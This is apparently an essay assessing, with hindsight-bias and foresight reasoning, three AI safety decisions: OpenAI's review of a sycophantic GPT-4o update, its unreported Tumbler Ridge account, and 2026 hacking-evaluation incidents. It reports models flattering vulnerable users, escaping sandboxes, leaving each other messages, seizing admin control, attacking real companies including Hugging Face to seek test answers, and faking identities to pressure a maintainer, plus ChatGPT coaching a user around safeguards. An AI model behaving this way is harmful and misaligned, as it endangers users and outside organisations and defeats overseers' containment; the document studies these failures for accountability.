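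### What AI testing lacks

NASA's reporting scheme works partly because the FAA can suspend a pilot's certificate, so a promise not to do so is valuable. AI evaluators have no licence to lose and are more likely to fear losing access to models, losing clients or being sued. No single regulator could promise to protect them from all of these.

Aviation also has a common vocabulary for near misses. Controllers know when they have lost separation because the rules usually set a minimum distance between aircraft. AI testers have no equivalent for deciding whether a model's cheating on a test is a near miss or just common model behavior. Airliners stay in service for decades, so a report about a confusing instrument can stay useful for years. Developers replace AI models within months, although reports about badly designed tests might stay relevant for longer.

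The easiest part of aviation's system for AI safety to copy is an independent body that receives reports and cannot punish the people who send them. Anonymity would be much harder to provide. NASA receives around 30,000 reports a year, according to Dekker and Laursen, so one pilot's account of a missed instruction is hard to trace. But only a few outside groups test each leading AI model, so a developer could probably identify who wrote a report from the test it describes.

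## The GPT-4o update that testers thought felt wrong

In May 2025 OpenAI published an account of how a faulty ChatGPT update had passed the company's own review. OpenAI looked for causes and blamed no individual, as an aviation safety report would, but it was investigating itself. It also disclosed that some testers had felt uneasy about the update before launch. That disclosure makes the decision to launch look terrible, and probably worse than it was.

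### Five days in April

OpenAI began rolling out the update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 24 April and finished the next day, according to its report *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Users quickly complained of *sycophancy*, meaning excessive agreement with the user. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, *The New York Times*, 2025) reports that one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists a more worrying exchange, in which a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT said it was proud of them.

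On Sunday night OpenAI changed ChatGPT's standing instructions to quickly limit the update's effect. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

The fault came from training, in which OpenAI has a model write answers, scores them with several "reward signals", and adjusts the model towards the answers that score well. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

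### What each stage of review showed

Four kinds of check stood between the new model and the public:

| Stage | What OpenAI was checking | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations, using prepared test sets | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Whether the model felt helpful, respectful and in line with OpenAI's rules | Some testers felt it was slightly off |
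| Safety evaluations | Mostly whether malicious users could do direct harm, plus answers on subjects such as suicide | Nothing that blocked the launch |
| A/B test, comparing versions on a small share of users | Ratings, preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

None of these stages included a specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI hadn't told the expert testers to look for it either, and some of them were more concerned about a change in tone and style. The company had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results because of a few people's subjective doubts. It released the update and wrote a week later that "this was the wrong call".

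The trial with users was a poor way to settle those doubts. People often like flattery, so a sycophantic model would probably do well in it. The trial also counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that OpenAI had just added to the training, so OpenAI was partly testing the model on what it had trained it to do.

An average score would also hide harm to a small minority. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A trial with 10,000 typical users would include about seven such people, and their reactions would hardly affect the overall rating.

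### Was launching the wrong call?

OpenAI reached its verdict after the public reaction, so it needs checking against the foresight standard. The testers' unease is strong evidence of a problem only if they rarely felt it about updates that turned out well. OpenAI mentioned five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024, but it didn't publish how often testers had similar doubts about those updates.

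Suppose, for illustration, that one update in ten is seriously flawed and that testers feel something is off in 80% of those.

| How often testers feel the same about good updates | Chance that an update they doubt is flawed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 64% |
| 20% | 31% |
| 60% | 13% |

Suppose also that launching a flawed update is five times as bad as delaying a good one. By the threshold formula applied earlier to social workers, OpenAI should delay any update with more than a 17% chance of being flawed. It should have delayed this one if testers had similar doubts about 5% or 20% of good updates, but not if they had doubts about 60%. Good test results would normally lower the estimated chance of a flaw, but users' approval is weak evidence of whether a model flatters them.

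OpenAI could still find out how informative the testers' doubts were by giving new testers unlabelled conversations from this update and earlier ones, and counting how often they objected to each update. Five updates would be a small sample, but they would provide some evidence.

OpenAI could also have delayed the update for a few days instead of withholding it, asked the testers what felt off, and had them try to reproduce it. That would have made sense even if testers were often uneasy, because asking takes so little time. By the foresight standard, launching without following up the doubts was probably a mistake, but a fairly ordinary one, since many sensible managers would have trusted three sets of good results over a vague feeling.

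### The missing test

The lack of a sycophancy test is harder to defend, because OpenAI already knew about the risk. Its staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". OpenAI had also explicitly ruled out sycophancy in the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. The company was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made that research part of the review before launch.

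Ways to test for sycophancy also existed. Anthropic had developed an evaluation for it in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, and Georgetown Law pointed to test sets that anyone could download. The fault was common enough to detect, since users noticed it within two days. If the model had blatantly flattered people in only 5% of relevant conversations, a reviewer who tried 100 of them would have had more than a 99% chance of seeing at least one example.

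One objection is that critics can always name a missing test afterwards, and that a large AI company must discuss far more risks than it can test for. For example, OpenAI had evaluations for made-up facts and deception, but mostly used them to track progress and seldom to block a launch. A critic therefore has to show that sycophancy stood out from the other risks beforehand.

In this case it did, because OpenAI's change to the training made sycophancy more likely. Anthropic had shown in 2023 that systems trained to predict human preferences sometimes favour a convincing, flattering answer over a correct one. So anyone adding users' ratings to the training in April 2025 had a specific reason to check for flattery before launch.

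The expert testers did rather well, because they noticed something wrong without having been asked to look for it. Whoever decided what the review would cover was at fault for leaving it out, and OpenAI has not named that person. In July 2025 Georgetown Law was still asking who had authorised the release.

### How a doubt becomes a warning

Hindsight makes the people who approved the update look reckless. It also makes the testers' doubts look clearer than they may have been, a change readers can trace through successive accounts.

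OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared on 29 April and did not mention the testers' doubts. On 2 May the company wrote that some expert testers had indicated that the model "felt" slightly off. Within days FXStreet reported this under the title *OpenAI ignored experts when it released overly agreeable ChatGPT* (2025). By July Georgetown Law was describing a launch "despite recognized issues". Later, in retelling the *Times* investigation, The Decoder wrote that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had "warned against the release".

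Some of this hardening may reflect better information. Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. A member of Model Behavior, the team that worked on tone, told them the team had said that the update felt off and was too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If that happened before the launch, the testers had correctly identified the fault, and "slightly off" greatly understated what OpenAI had heard.

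But the employees were speaking months later, after several families had sued over deaths, and hindsight may have made them remember the doubts as clearer than they were. OpenAI had an interest in making the doubts sound vague. Messages sent before 25 April would be much better evidence than either account.

Even the *Times* version does not show that the team recommended stopping the launch, so "warned against the release" overstates what the team did. The *Times* version is also a weaker claim than the one in the Tumbler Ridge case, where OpenAI allegedly overruled safety staff before a shooting.

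In March 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. In hindsight the emails seem like an early description of the problem, but a company with hundreds of millions of users presumably receives many strange emails.

The blogger Simon Willison, who had found OpenAI's first explanation thin, praised the second as similar to a good report on a service outage. His post *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (Willison, 2025) called OpenAI's decision to follow the metrics rather than the testers "the biggest miss". He may well be right, but he too was writing after the update had failed. If users had loved it, few people would have criticised OpenAI for trusting a trial with real users over its own staff's taste.

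OpenAI replaced the April update with the previous version, from late March, which it described as more balanced. Yet Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included the March one. The March update had also passed OpenAI's review, but the company examined only the April launch in its account of what went wrong. If the reviewers missed sycophancy in March as well, they made much the same mistake twice and explained it only after the public outcry.

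Vague doubts are also easy to record. A tester who writes "slightly off" about every update will appear to have predicted every failure, and nobody will count the launches that went fine. A more useful note would be specific, such as "it praises bad business plans; I think there's a 40% chance that users will complain; try 20 more". A manager could act on that before the launch, and an investigator could later check how accurate the tester's predictions were.

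### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its review and to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches on qualitative signals even when the A/B tests looked good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight, let some volunteers try certain updates early, and publish the known limitations of each update.

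Giving testers' doubts more weight seems right, since the testers had noticed a problem that didn't show up in the numbers. But the rule could encourage defensive caution if any unexplained unease is enough to stop an update. Recording how often doubts delayed a launch, and what further testing then found, would show whether OpenAI's balance was reasonable.

Outsiders could not check whether OpenAI kept its promises. In July 2025, Georgetown Law noted that the company had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them.

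The best evidence of improvement concerns GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025. Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the nonprofit Common Sense Media, found that it was better at detecting mental health problems, though it missed harmful patterns over long conversations. An MIT lab also found it significantly better in simulated mental health crises. These results suggest that OpenAI had taken the problem seriously. They can't show that the new review caused the improvement, because GPT-5 was a different model with different training.

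Fortune (2025) reported that some users thought OpenAI had overcorrected and complained that they had lost a friend. In October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and declared a "Code Orange". A linked memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year, Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported. A tester who voiced unease about a popular update that autumn would still have been arguing against the company's growth target.

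### What the lawsuits can show

Most of the growing number of lawsuits over ChatGPT concern GPT-4o in general, so their allegations are poor evidence for judging the April review. The update was in full use for only a few days. Adam Raine, a Californian teenager whose parents are suing OpenAI, took his own life earlier that April, before the update was released. *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) concerns a woman who died in July, two months after OpenAI had withdrawn it. If the families are right about what caused these deaths, the danger extended well beyond one bad update, and restoring the March version did not remove it.

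Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. ChatGPT has so many users that some would have had a crisis anyway, so the courts will have to examine what it contributed to each case.

Critics can also confuse the update with GPT-4o's original launch in May 2024. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of safety testing into a week before that launch and that Altman overruled staff who wanted more time. These allegations may reflect the company's habits, but they are not evidence of how it reviewed the update eleven months later.

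In February, a judge grouped 12 private suits and paused them until a trial judge was assigned (Superior Court of California, *Order Re*, 2026). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight more states sued in October, alleging among other things that OpenAI used sycophancy to make people dependent on ChatGPT and tested its models too little.

A subpoena may reveal more about the April decision than the complaints do. In June 2026 a coalition of 42 states subpoenaed OpenAI for records, including details about sycophancy (Harvey, 2026, *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*). OpenAI said it would respond "constructively" (Fortune, 2026). If the records include the testers' messages, investigators could see what the testers wrote before anyone knew the outcome.

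That would be fairer to everyone involved, but it could make later testers less candid. Florida has already quoted OpenAI's first public explanation as an admission against the company. Testers who expect lawyers to read their messages may not mention vague doubts, just as some British doctors kept quiet about their mistakes after the Bawa-Garba case.

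## OpenAI's decision not to alert police before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

According to a group of lawsuits, two OpenAI employees worried in June 2025 that a ChatGPT user in Canada posed a credible threat of serious violence. Their concern was much more specific than that of the testers of OpenAI's GPT-4o update, who could only say that it felt slightly off. OpenAI closed the user's account but did not tell the police, and more than seven months later she killed eight people.

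These employees were assessing a user rather than a model, but like other safety reviewers they had to decide whether incomplete evidence justified an alarm. They could err by reporting a harmless user to the police, which is a false alarm, or by staying silent about a dangerous one, which is equivalent to a false approval.

### From the ban to the shooting

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, gave the company's account in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February. An automated system had flagged Jesse Van Rootselaar's account, and human reviewers then considered whether she had broken the usage rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account in June 2025 but did not contact the police because it had found no "credible and imminent planning" in what it could see at the time.

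Van Rootselaar set up a second account. OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who return, but it missed her, and the company found the account only after her name became public.

On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before shooting herself, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

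O'Leary told the minister that OpenAI would report the June 2025 account if the company discovered it today. Sam Altman later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police. Neither statement establishes that the decision was wrong at the time, though both sound like admissions. Altman's apology came after the massacre and is not evidence of what anyone could have known beforehand. Whoever applied the newer criteria to the old account presumably knew whose it was, which may have influenced their judgment. OpenAI could check O'Leary's claim by removing identifying details from the June 2025 file, mixing it with other accounts flagged that month, and asking fresh reviewers which ones they would report.

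### Reviewers and managers

O'Leary wrote that "we" had not identified a sufficient threat, which leaves open whether the reviewers and their managers agreed. The lawsuits allege that they did not. *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) reports the plaintiffs' claim that two employees who reviewed the account recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. British Columbia's suit, announced on 21 September, alleges that the review team wanted to tell the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and that the company's leadership refused, according to *B.C. sues OpenAI over deadly Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (Weichel, 2026). Other suits blame OpenAI's global affairs team, led by the political strategist Chris Lehane, and claim that executives put the company's image ahead of safety. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026)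 reports that OpenAI denies those claims. No court has tested these allegations.

O'Leary's letter is compatible with some of them. Managers could have received a recommendation to call the police and concluded that the case fell short of the company's threshold. Records from June 2025 should show what happened, and whose judgement to examine depends on the answer:

| What the records might show | Whose judgement to examine | What to ask |
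|---|---|---|
| Reviewers recommended a referral, the criteria allowed it, and managers refused | The managers' | What reasons did they give at the time? |
| Reviewers recommended a referral, but the criteria ruled it out | That of whoever wrote the criteria | Why did a credible threat also have to be imminent? |
| Reviewers did not recommend a referral | The reviewers' | Did they miss or misread anything in the account? |

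The criteria for alerting police may turn out to matter most. Two reviewers could have thought the threat credible, as the plaintiffs claim, while managers honestly replied that nothing suggested an attack soon. Defending the managers on the grounds that the attack came more than seven months later would rely on hindsight as much as the critics' arguments do, because nobody knew that in June.

A written recommendation from the two reviewers would be strong evidence because the shooting could not have influenced it. But as with the GPT-4o testers' doubts, its strength depends on how often they made such recommendations. If managers refused because a police report might embarrass the company, their decision would have been bad even if Van Rootselaar had never hurt anyone.

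### A therapist's duty to protect

Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, argued in a court filing in October that OpenAI had a duty like a psychotherapist's. California's Supreme Court held in its 1976 *Tarasoff* decision that a therapist who determines that a patient may be dangerous must take steps to protect potential victims. Stacey said that ChatGPT played a therapist-like role for some users, including Van Rootselaar. OpenAI replied that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist.

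The comparison with therapists also has a practical limit, because a therapist has usually met the patient and can ask what a remark meant, while OpenAI's reviewers read messages from a stranger who may, for example, be writing a crime novel.

Jurors judging therapists in such cases are susceptible to hindsight bias. Labine and Labine (1996), in *Determinations of Negligence and the Hindsight Bias*, gave 297 local residents written cases in which a therapist treated a potentially dangerous patient. The therapist acted the same way in each version, but some participants read that the patient became violent, some read that he did not, and some learned no outcome. Those who read about violence were more likely to find the therapist negligent than the other two groups were. They also rated the violence as more foreseeable and the therapist's actions as less reasonable.

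The study's abstract links this result to a review of hindsight research by Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, who estimated that 18% to 27% of observers might change their decision on learning that an event had occurred, if the task was unfamiliar. In a jury of twelve, that would be two or three people. Jurors in the OpenAI cases would have even less to guide them than those in *Tarasoff* cases, because therapists have professional standards for assessing a dangerous patient. Psychiatrists may be somewhat less affected by hindsight than lay people. Knowing about a killing still raises their estimates of how dangerous the patient was, but seems to have less effect on whether they call the care negligent.

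British Columbia claims in its suit that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". That is possible, but a call might not have been enough, as the *Tarasoff* case shows. The therapist told campus police about his patient, and they briefly detained the man but released him because he seemed rational. He killed Tatiana Tarasoff about two months later. Judging what a call about Van Rootselaar would have achieved requires knowing what the RCMP could lawfully have done with a report in June 2025 and what else they knew about her.

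### Why most referrals would be false alarms

Serious violence is rare even among people who write alarming things, so a careful reviewer who reports users to the police will mostly report harmless ones. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 flagged accounts belongs to someone who will go on to commit serious violence. Suppose also that reviewers report 90% of these people and wrongly report 1% of the rest. (All three numbers are invented.) A million flagged accounts would then divide like this:

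| | Will commit violence | Will not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported to police | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
| Not reported | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |
| All flagged accounts | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 referrals, about 0.9%, are correct. Even if 0.1% of harmless cases were referred instead of 1%, only about 8% of referrals would be correct.

The reports might still be worth making. In this example there are 111 false alarms for every correct referral. By the reasoning applied earlier to social workers, reporting is justified if missing a dangerous user is more than 111 times as bad as reporting a harmless one. Many people would accept 111 awkward phone calls from a police officer to stop a school shooting, but fewer would accept armed police arriving at 111 homes. If the police could prevent only one in ten of the attacks reported to them, there would be about 1,100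 false alarms for each attack prevented.

The 0.9% is an average, and a particular account may contain much stronger evidence. For the chance of violence to rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10, the account's contents would have to be about 1,100 times as likely to come from a future attacker as from another flagged user. A plan naming a school and a date might be strong enough evidence, but violent fantasies alone probably would not be, because many other flagged users presumably have them.

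It isn't yet clear whether Van Rootselaar's first account gave reviewers enough reason to alert police. *Mother Jones* magazine reported in the autumn that ChatGPT had advised her on getting round its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fictional or hypothetical. It also reported that ChatGPT had called an ammunition device she had made with a 3D printer "super cute". Only messages sent before the June 2025 ban bear on what the reviewers should have done, however damning the exchanges sound. Later messages bear on why OpenAI failed to catch the second account and on how ChatGPT behaved.

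### Which rules changed before the shooting

OpenAI's referral criteria became more flexible at some point between the ban and the letter, and further changes followed:

| When | What OpenAI changed or promised |
|---|---|
| "Several months" before 26 February 2026 | It could report a user who had not discussed a target, means and timing, and mental health and behavioural experts helped with hard cases |
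| 26 February | It promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular checks on the thresholds of its automated systems |
| July | It began telling parents when it closed a teenager's linked account over violence |
| 30 October | It announced tighter limits on what ChatGPT says about past mass attacks, an automatic end to chats that fixate on violence, and a public safety report every six months |

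Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) describes the July and October changes. In April, OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) had set out the stages of review. Software flags an account, and a trained person reads the conversation in context. A small number of cases then go to a deeper investigation with structured criteria, and OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". OpenAI therefore kept the word "imminent", although a user no longer had to spell out a plan.

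Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reports that journalists asked exactly when the criteria had changed, but OpenAI did not answer. If O'Leary's "several months" is accurate, the change came before the shooting, which makes the old criteria harder to defend. OpenAI had apparently worked out with experts that its rules were too rigid before anyone had died, so the change would not have been a reaction to the outcome, as it might be when a company loosens its rules after a disaster.

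It also raises the question of whether OpenAI rechecked the accounts it had banned under the old rules. O'Leary did not mention a recheck. Reviewing every old ban might have been impractical, but if reviewers did recommend calling the police about a few of those accounts, rechecking those few would have taken very little time. The question does not depend on hindsight, because anyone changing a threshold could have thought of the cases that had narrowly missed it.

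### More than 200 referrals

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, noted that the company gave no figure for any earlier quarter and did not break the total down by country, type of threat or result. People outside OpenAI therefore can't tell whether referrals had risen since the shooting.

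Other published figures don't fill the gap. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives 28 emergency requests for user data from January to June 2026, but governments sent those to OpenAI. The same page counts 126,597 reports to the American clearinghouse for missing and exploited children. These concern child safety and are so numerous that they would hide any change in reports of planned violence.

The total suggests that OpenAI is more selective than the reviewers in the invented example, who made about 10,000 referrals per million flagged accounts. It could also mean that OpenAI flags far fewer than a million accounts in a quarter.

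OpenAI said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots and linked to two news stories in support. One was about a cyberstalking case in Florida, and the other was about a 36-year-old Brazilian farmer accused of discussing with ChatGPT, over two months, how to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held him for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and complains that OpenAI handed over his messages without ChatGPT's replies.

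If those dates are right, his detention began around 20 June, so OpenAI must have reported him before the third quarter started, and his case can't be one of the 200. The case also shows how difficult it is to measure success. The child is alive, but that doesn't show whether the referral saved the child's life or put a man in jail for 54 days over things he would never have done.

OpenAI faces 41 lawsuits over one unreported account, which gives it a strong reason to report doubtful cases. To tell whether this leads to defensive caution or an overdue correction, researchers would need quarterly counts of flagged accounts and police referrals since early 2025, and what the police found when they followed up. OpenAI's first safety report, due in early 2027, will cover July to December 2026, so it may not include figures from before the shooting.

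### Privacy and the families' reply

Soon after the shooting, Geist argued in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* against wider reporting to police on privacy grounds. He distinguished regulating what a chatbot tells people from making a company monitor what people tell the chatbot. He warned that a low threshold for reporting could expose innocent users to a police investigation "or worse". He also doubted that the duty would stop at chatbots, because technology companies also handle people's emails, text messages and stored documents, and the same rule could presumably reach almost everything people write.

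Geist thought people should judge OpenAI on its processes and whether it followed them. This is close to the foresight standard and helps correct the tendency to judge the company by the deaths alone. But a company can faithfully follow a bad process, so people should also examine the criteria it used.

The families' claim is narrower than the policy Geist feared. They say that OpenAI had already flagged the account, that its employees had read the messages, and that two of those employees had recognised a credible threat. Calling the police at that point would not have required reading anyone else's conversations. This is a good reply to Geist if the allegation about the two reviewers is true. Otherwise, the families are asking for a lower threshold for calling the police, and Geist's objection applies in full.

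Even a narrow legal duty to report threats could discourage companies from looking for them. If a company became liable once its reviewers recognised a threat, it could reduce its liability by employing fewer reviewers or telling them to write less down. A rule would therefore have to require a reasonable amount of review as well as a report when reviewers find a threat.

David Eby, British Columbia's premier, called OpenAI's revised criteria "cold comfort". He said companies could not be trusted to set their own thresholds and wanted a national minimum standard for reporting. Canada's privacy law did not require private companies to report troubling behaviour to the police. Geist opposed lowering the threshold for reporting, but he wanted companies to publish their criteria and yearly totals of their disclosures, and he accepted that the government could develop uniform rules if those criteria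 proved too strict. Publishing the criteria would also help reviewers, who could later show which standard they had been told to apply.

### The state of the cases

The plaintiffs in the 41 suits include victims' families, survivors, the province and the local school district. Witnesses to the shooting filed 30 of the suits in September. Eby blamed OpenAI for those suits, saying it had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). That month, OpenAI asked the federal court in California to dismiss dozens of the claims so that courts in British Columbia could hear them (Weichel, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, 2026). The individual plaintiffs replied that nearly everyone who reviewed the account worked in California.

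On 18 November OpenAI and Altman asked the court to dismiss all the suits. They argued that they had no duty to warn the police, and that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots as it protects books and video games. If the court agrees that they had no duty, it may never have to decide whether the June 2025 decision was reasonable.

On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered that Van Rootselaar's conversations with ChatGPT be released on 8 December, except for those about weapons and explosives. OpenAI had wanted to keep all of them secret. Anyone who reads the released conversations will already know that the shooting happened.

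The conversations also will not show what the reviewers recommended or how their managers responded. British Columbia's privacy commissioner has ordered OpenAI to produce documents for a separate investigation, and OpenAI has asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026).

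## The AI testing failures of summer 2026 and who could have foreseen them

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that AI models had attacked or tried to attack real organisations during tests of their hacking skills. Google made a similar disclosure in September. Reviewers ran these tests to find out how dangerous the models were. In August Anthropic also admitted that its filters against biological weapons had not covered its contractors for about eleven months.

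It is tempting to treat the hacking incidents as one story. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* argued against this because different controls had failed in different cases. Some of the failures were also much easier to foresee than others:

| Case | What the reviewers assumed | What would have exposed the error | Was that normal practice? | Who noticed |
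|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | The isolated test environment would hold | Following up earlier signs that models were getting out | Yes, but OpenAI did it only in part | Hugging Face |
| Tests with the contractor Irregular | The test machines were offline | Trying the connection before each test | Experts disagree | Anthropic, in old records |
| AISI | Models would use the internet only to fetch tools | Watching the tests live | Not in AISI's tests of this kind | AISI's security team |
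| Anthropic's filters | The filters covered all outside users | Sending a forbidden request by every route | Unclear | Anthropic reported it |

### OpenAI's warnings before the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran them in a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment, with some safeguards off to measure their full abilities. From 8 July, models got onto the internet through a previously unknown flaw in a service that supplied them with software. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, having inferred that it might hold answers to the test.

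On those facts alone, this looks like the hardest failure to foresee, because nobody can check for a flaw that nobody knows about. But OpenAI's technical report also lists earlier trouble with the same service:

| Date | What OpenAI's staff learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Models were leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders of incident response were still unaware of the messages in early July |
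| 27 June | A security alert came from a hacking test in which models were misusing the service | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Models had taken administrator control of the service | Took it offline, repaired the known weaknesses and told its maker |
| 7 July | | Restarted the hacking tests |

The on-call staff had some excuse in June, because a hacking test naturally sets off alarms meant for hackers. An investigator would want to know how many similar alerts had come from harmless tests. But the staff had also found that the models were exchanging messages and using the service to move around the network, which nobody had intended.

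Restarting the tests on 7 July is harder to defend, because the models had found at least two flaws in that service since May and it was reasonable to expect a third. Still, many security teams would have considered the repairs sufficient. As with the dam at Brumadinho, the people in charge could see that the safety margin was thin without knowing what would trigger the failure. Whoever restarted the tests may never have heard about what happened in May. If so, OpenAI's main fault was in how it passed warnings along.

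OpenAI wrote that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have prompted a faster response, but this is too generous to the company because its staff had those signals at the time. One of the outside investigators described her surprise in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. This suggests that even specialists had not expected such an attack, though those outside OpenAI hadn't seen its alerts.

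Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. Three days later, after another internal alert, OpenAI found evidence that its own models might be the attackers.

### The open connection at Irregular

Irregular, an Israeli company with about 50 employees, builds simulated networks in which AI developers test their models. In a typical exercise, a model has to break into a fictional company and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the prompt told Claude it had no internet access, but the test machines were online. Claude came across real companies and attacked them. In the worst case, it reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Neither of the two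 victims Anthropic had managed to contact had noticed the attack.

ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* reported that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 also broke into a real company, and that Irregular called this the "exact same evaluation-environment issue". On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) reported a similar case, separate from the Hugging Face attack. In September, Sabin's (2026) *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* reported that Google's Gemini had broken into three companies.

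Anthropic found the problem because OpenAI had publicly disclosed the Hugging Face incident on 21 July. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its test records and stopped all its hacking tests. By 24 July it had identified three incidents, involving six runs out of 141,006.

Incidents this rare are easy to miss. Someone who read 1,000 of those records at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing one. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* puts the rate below 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. It adds that the models usually strayed only after hundreds of steps, in records full of behaviour that is supposed to look like an attack.

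But trying to open a public web page from an affected machine would have shown immediately that it was online, without anyone reading the records and whether or not a model ever misused the connection. Anthropic acknowledged that it would have helped to check every route to the internet beforehand and to watch the logs live. A live monitor would have had plenty of time to react, because each run lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, according to Anthropic's later assessment.

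In Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy called keeping models offline a matter of "basic control measures". Matt Fredrikson, who runs the testing company Gray Swan, thought that testers could follow every existing best practice and still need new ones. That is a good defence when a sandbox fails through an unknown flaw, but it is a weak one here because checking that a supposedly offline machine is offline is not a new idea.

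Irregular made a second mistake by giving a fictional company a name that matched a real web domain. It said it normally checks names, that this domain was not widely known, and that new domains can appear after a test is written. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected that these explanations imply different causes and that Irregular had not said which one applied (The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*). The domain's registration date would help settle this. If the domain already existed when Irregular wrote the test, the original check failed. Otherwise, Irregular should have repeated the check.

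Irregular also traced everything to a single scenario. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account that the first three incidents each occurred in a different scenario and only one involved the shared name.

### Access that AISI allowed on purpose

UK AISI knew the models it was testing were online, because it had deliberately let them download tools as a human attacker would. It had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of one challenge, using seven models. In ten of the runs, models took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these. In the most serious case, a model invented online identities to pressure someone into accepting malicious code into a public software project. The person refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

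AISI had judged the risk of open access acceptable for earlier models and admitted that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". Unlike Irregular and its customers, who had a fact wrong, AISI knew the facts but misjudged what the models would do. AISI said its settings were common practice in the field, so a comparable tester might well have chosen them too.

Two things count against AISI. It already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations, so it knew how to limit access. The evaluation also began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's models had broken out of a closed environment, while AISI's environment was open, but the news still gave anyone running hacking tests a good reason to reconsider internet access. Four days is not long for a government body to change its procedures, though Anthropic had stopped its tests within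 two days.

A short trial under close supervision would probably have revealed the danger. If 10 runs in 122 go wrong, 30 supervised runs have about a 92% chance of including at least one failure. The true chance was probably lower because the runs were not independent. Some models found and used accounts that an earlier model had left behind.

On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving the test system, and AISI stopped every run within about an hour. The team was relying on general security monitoring, and the unauthorised activity had been going on since 25 July.

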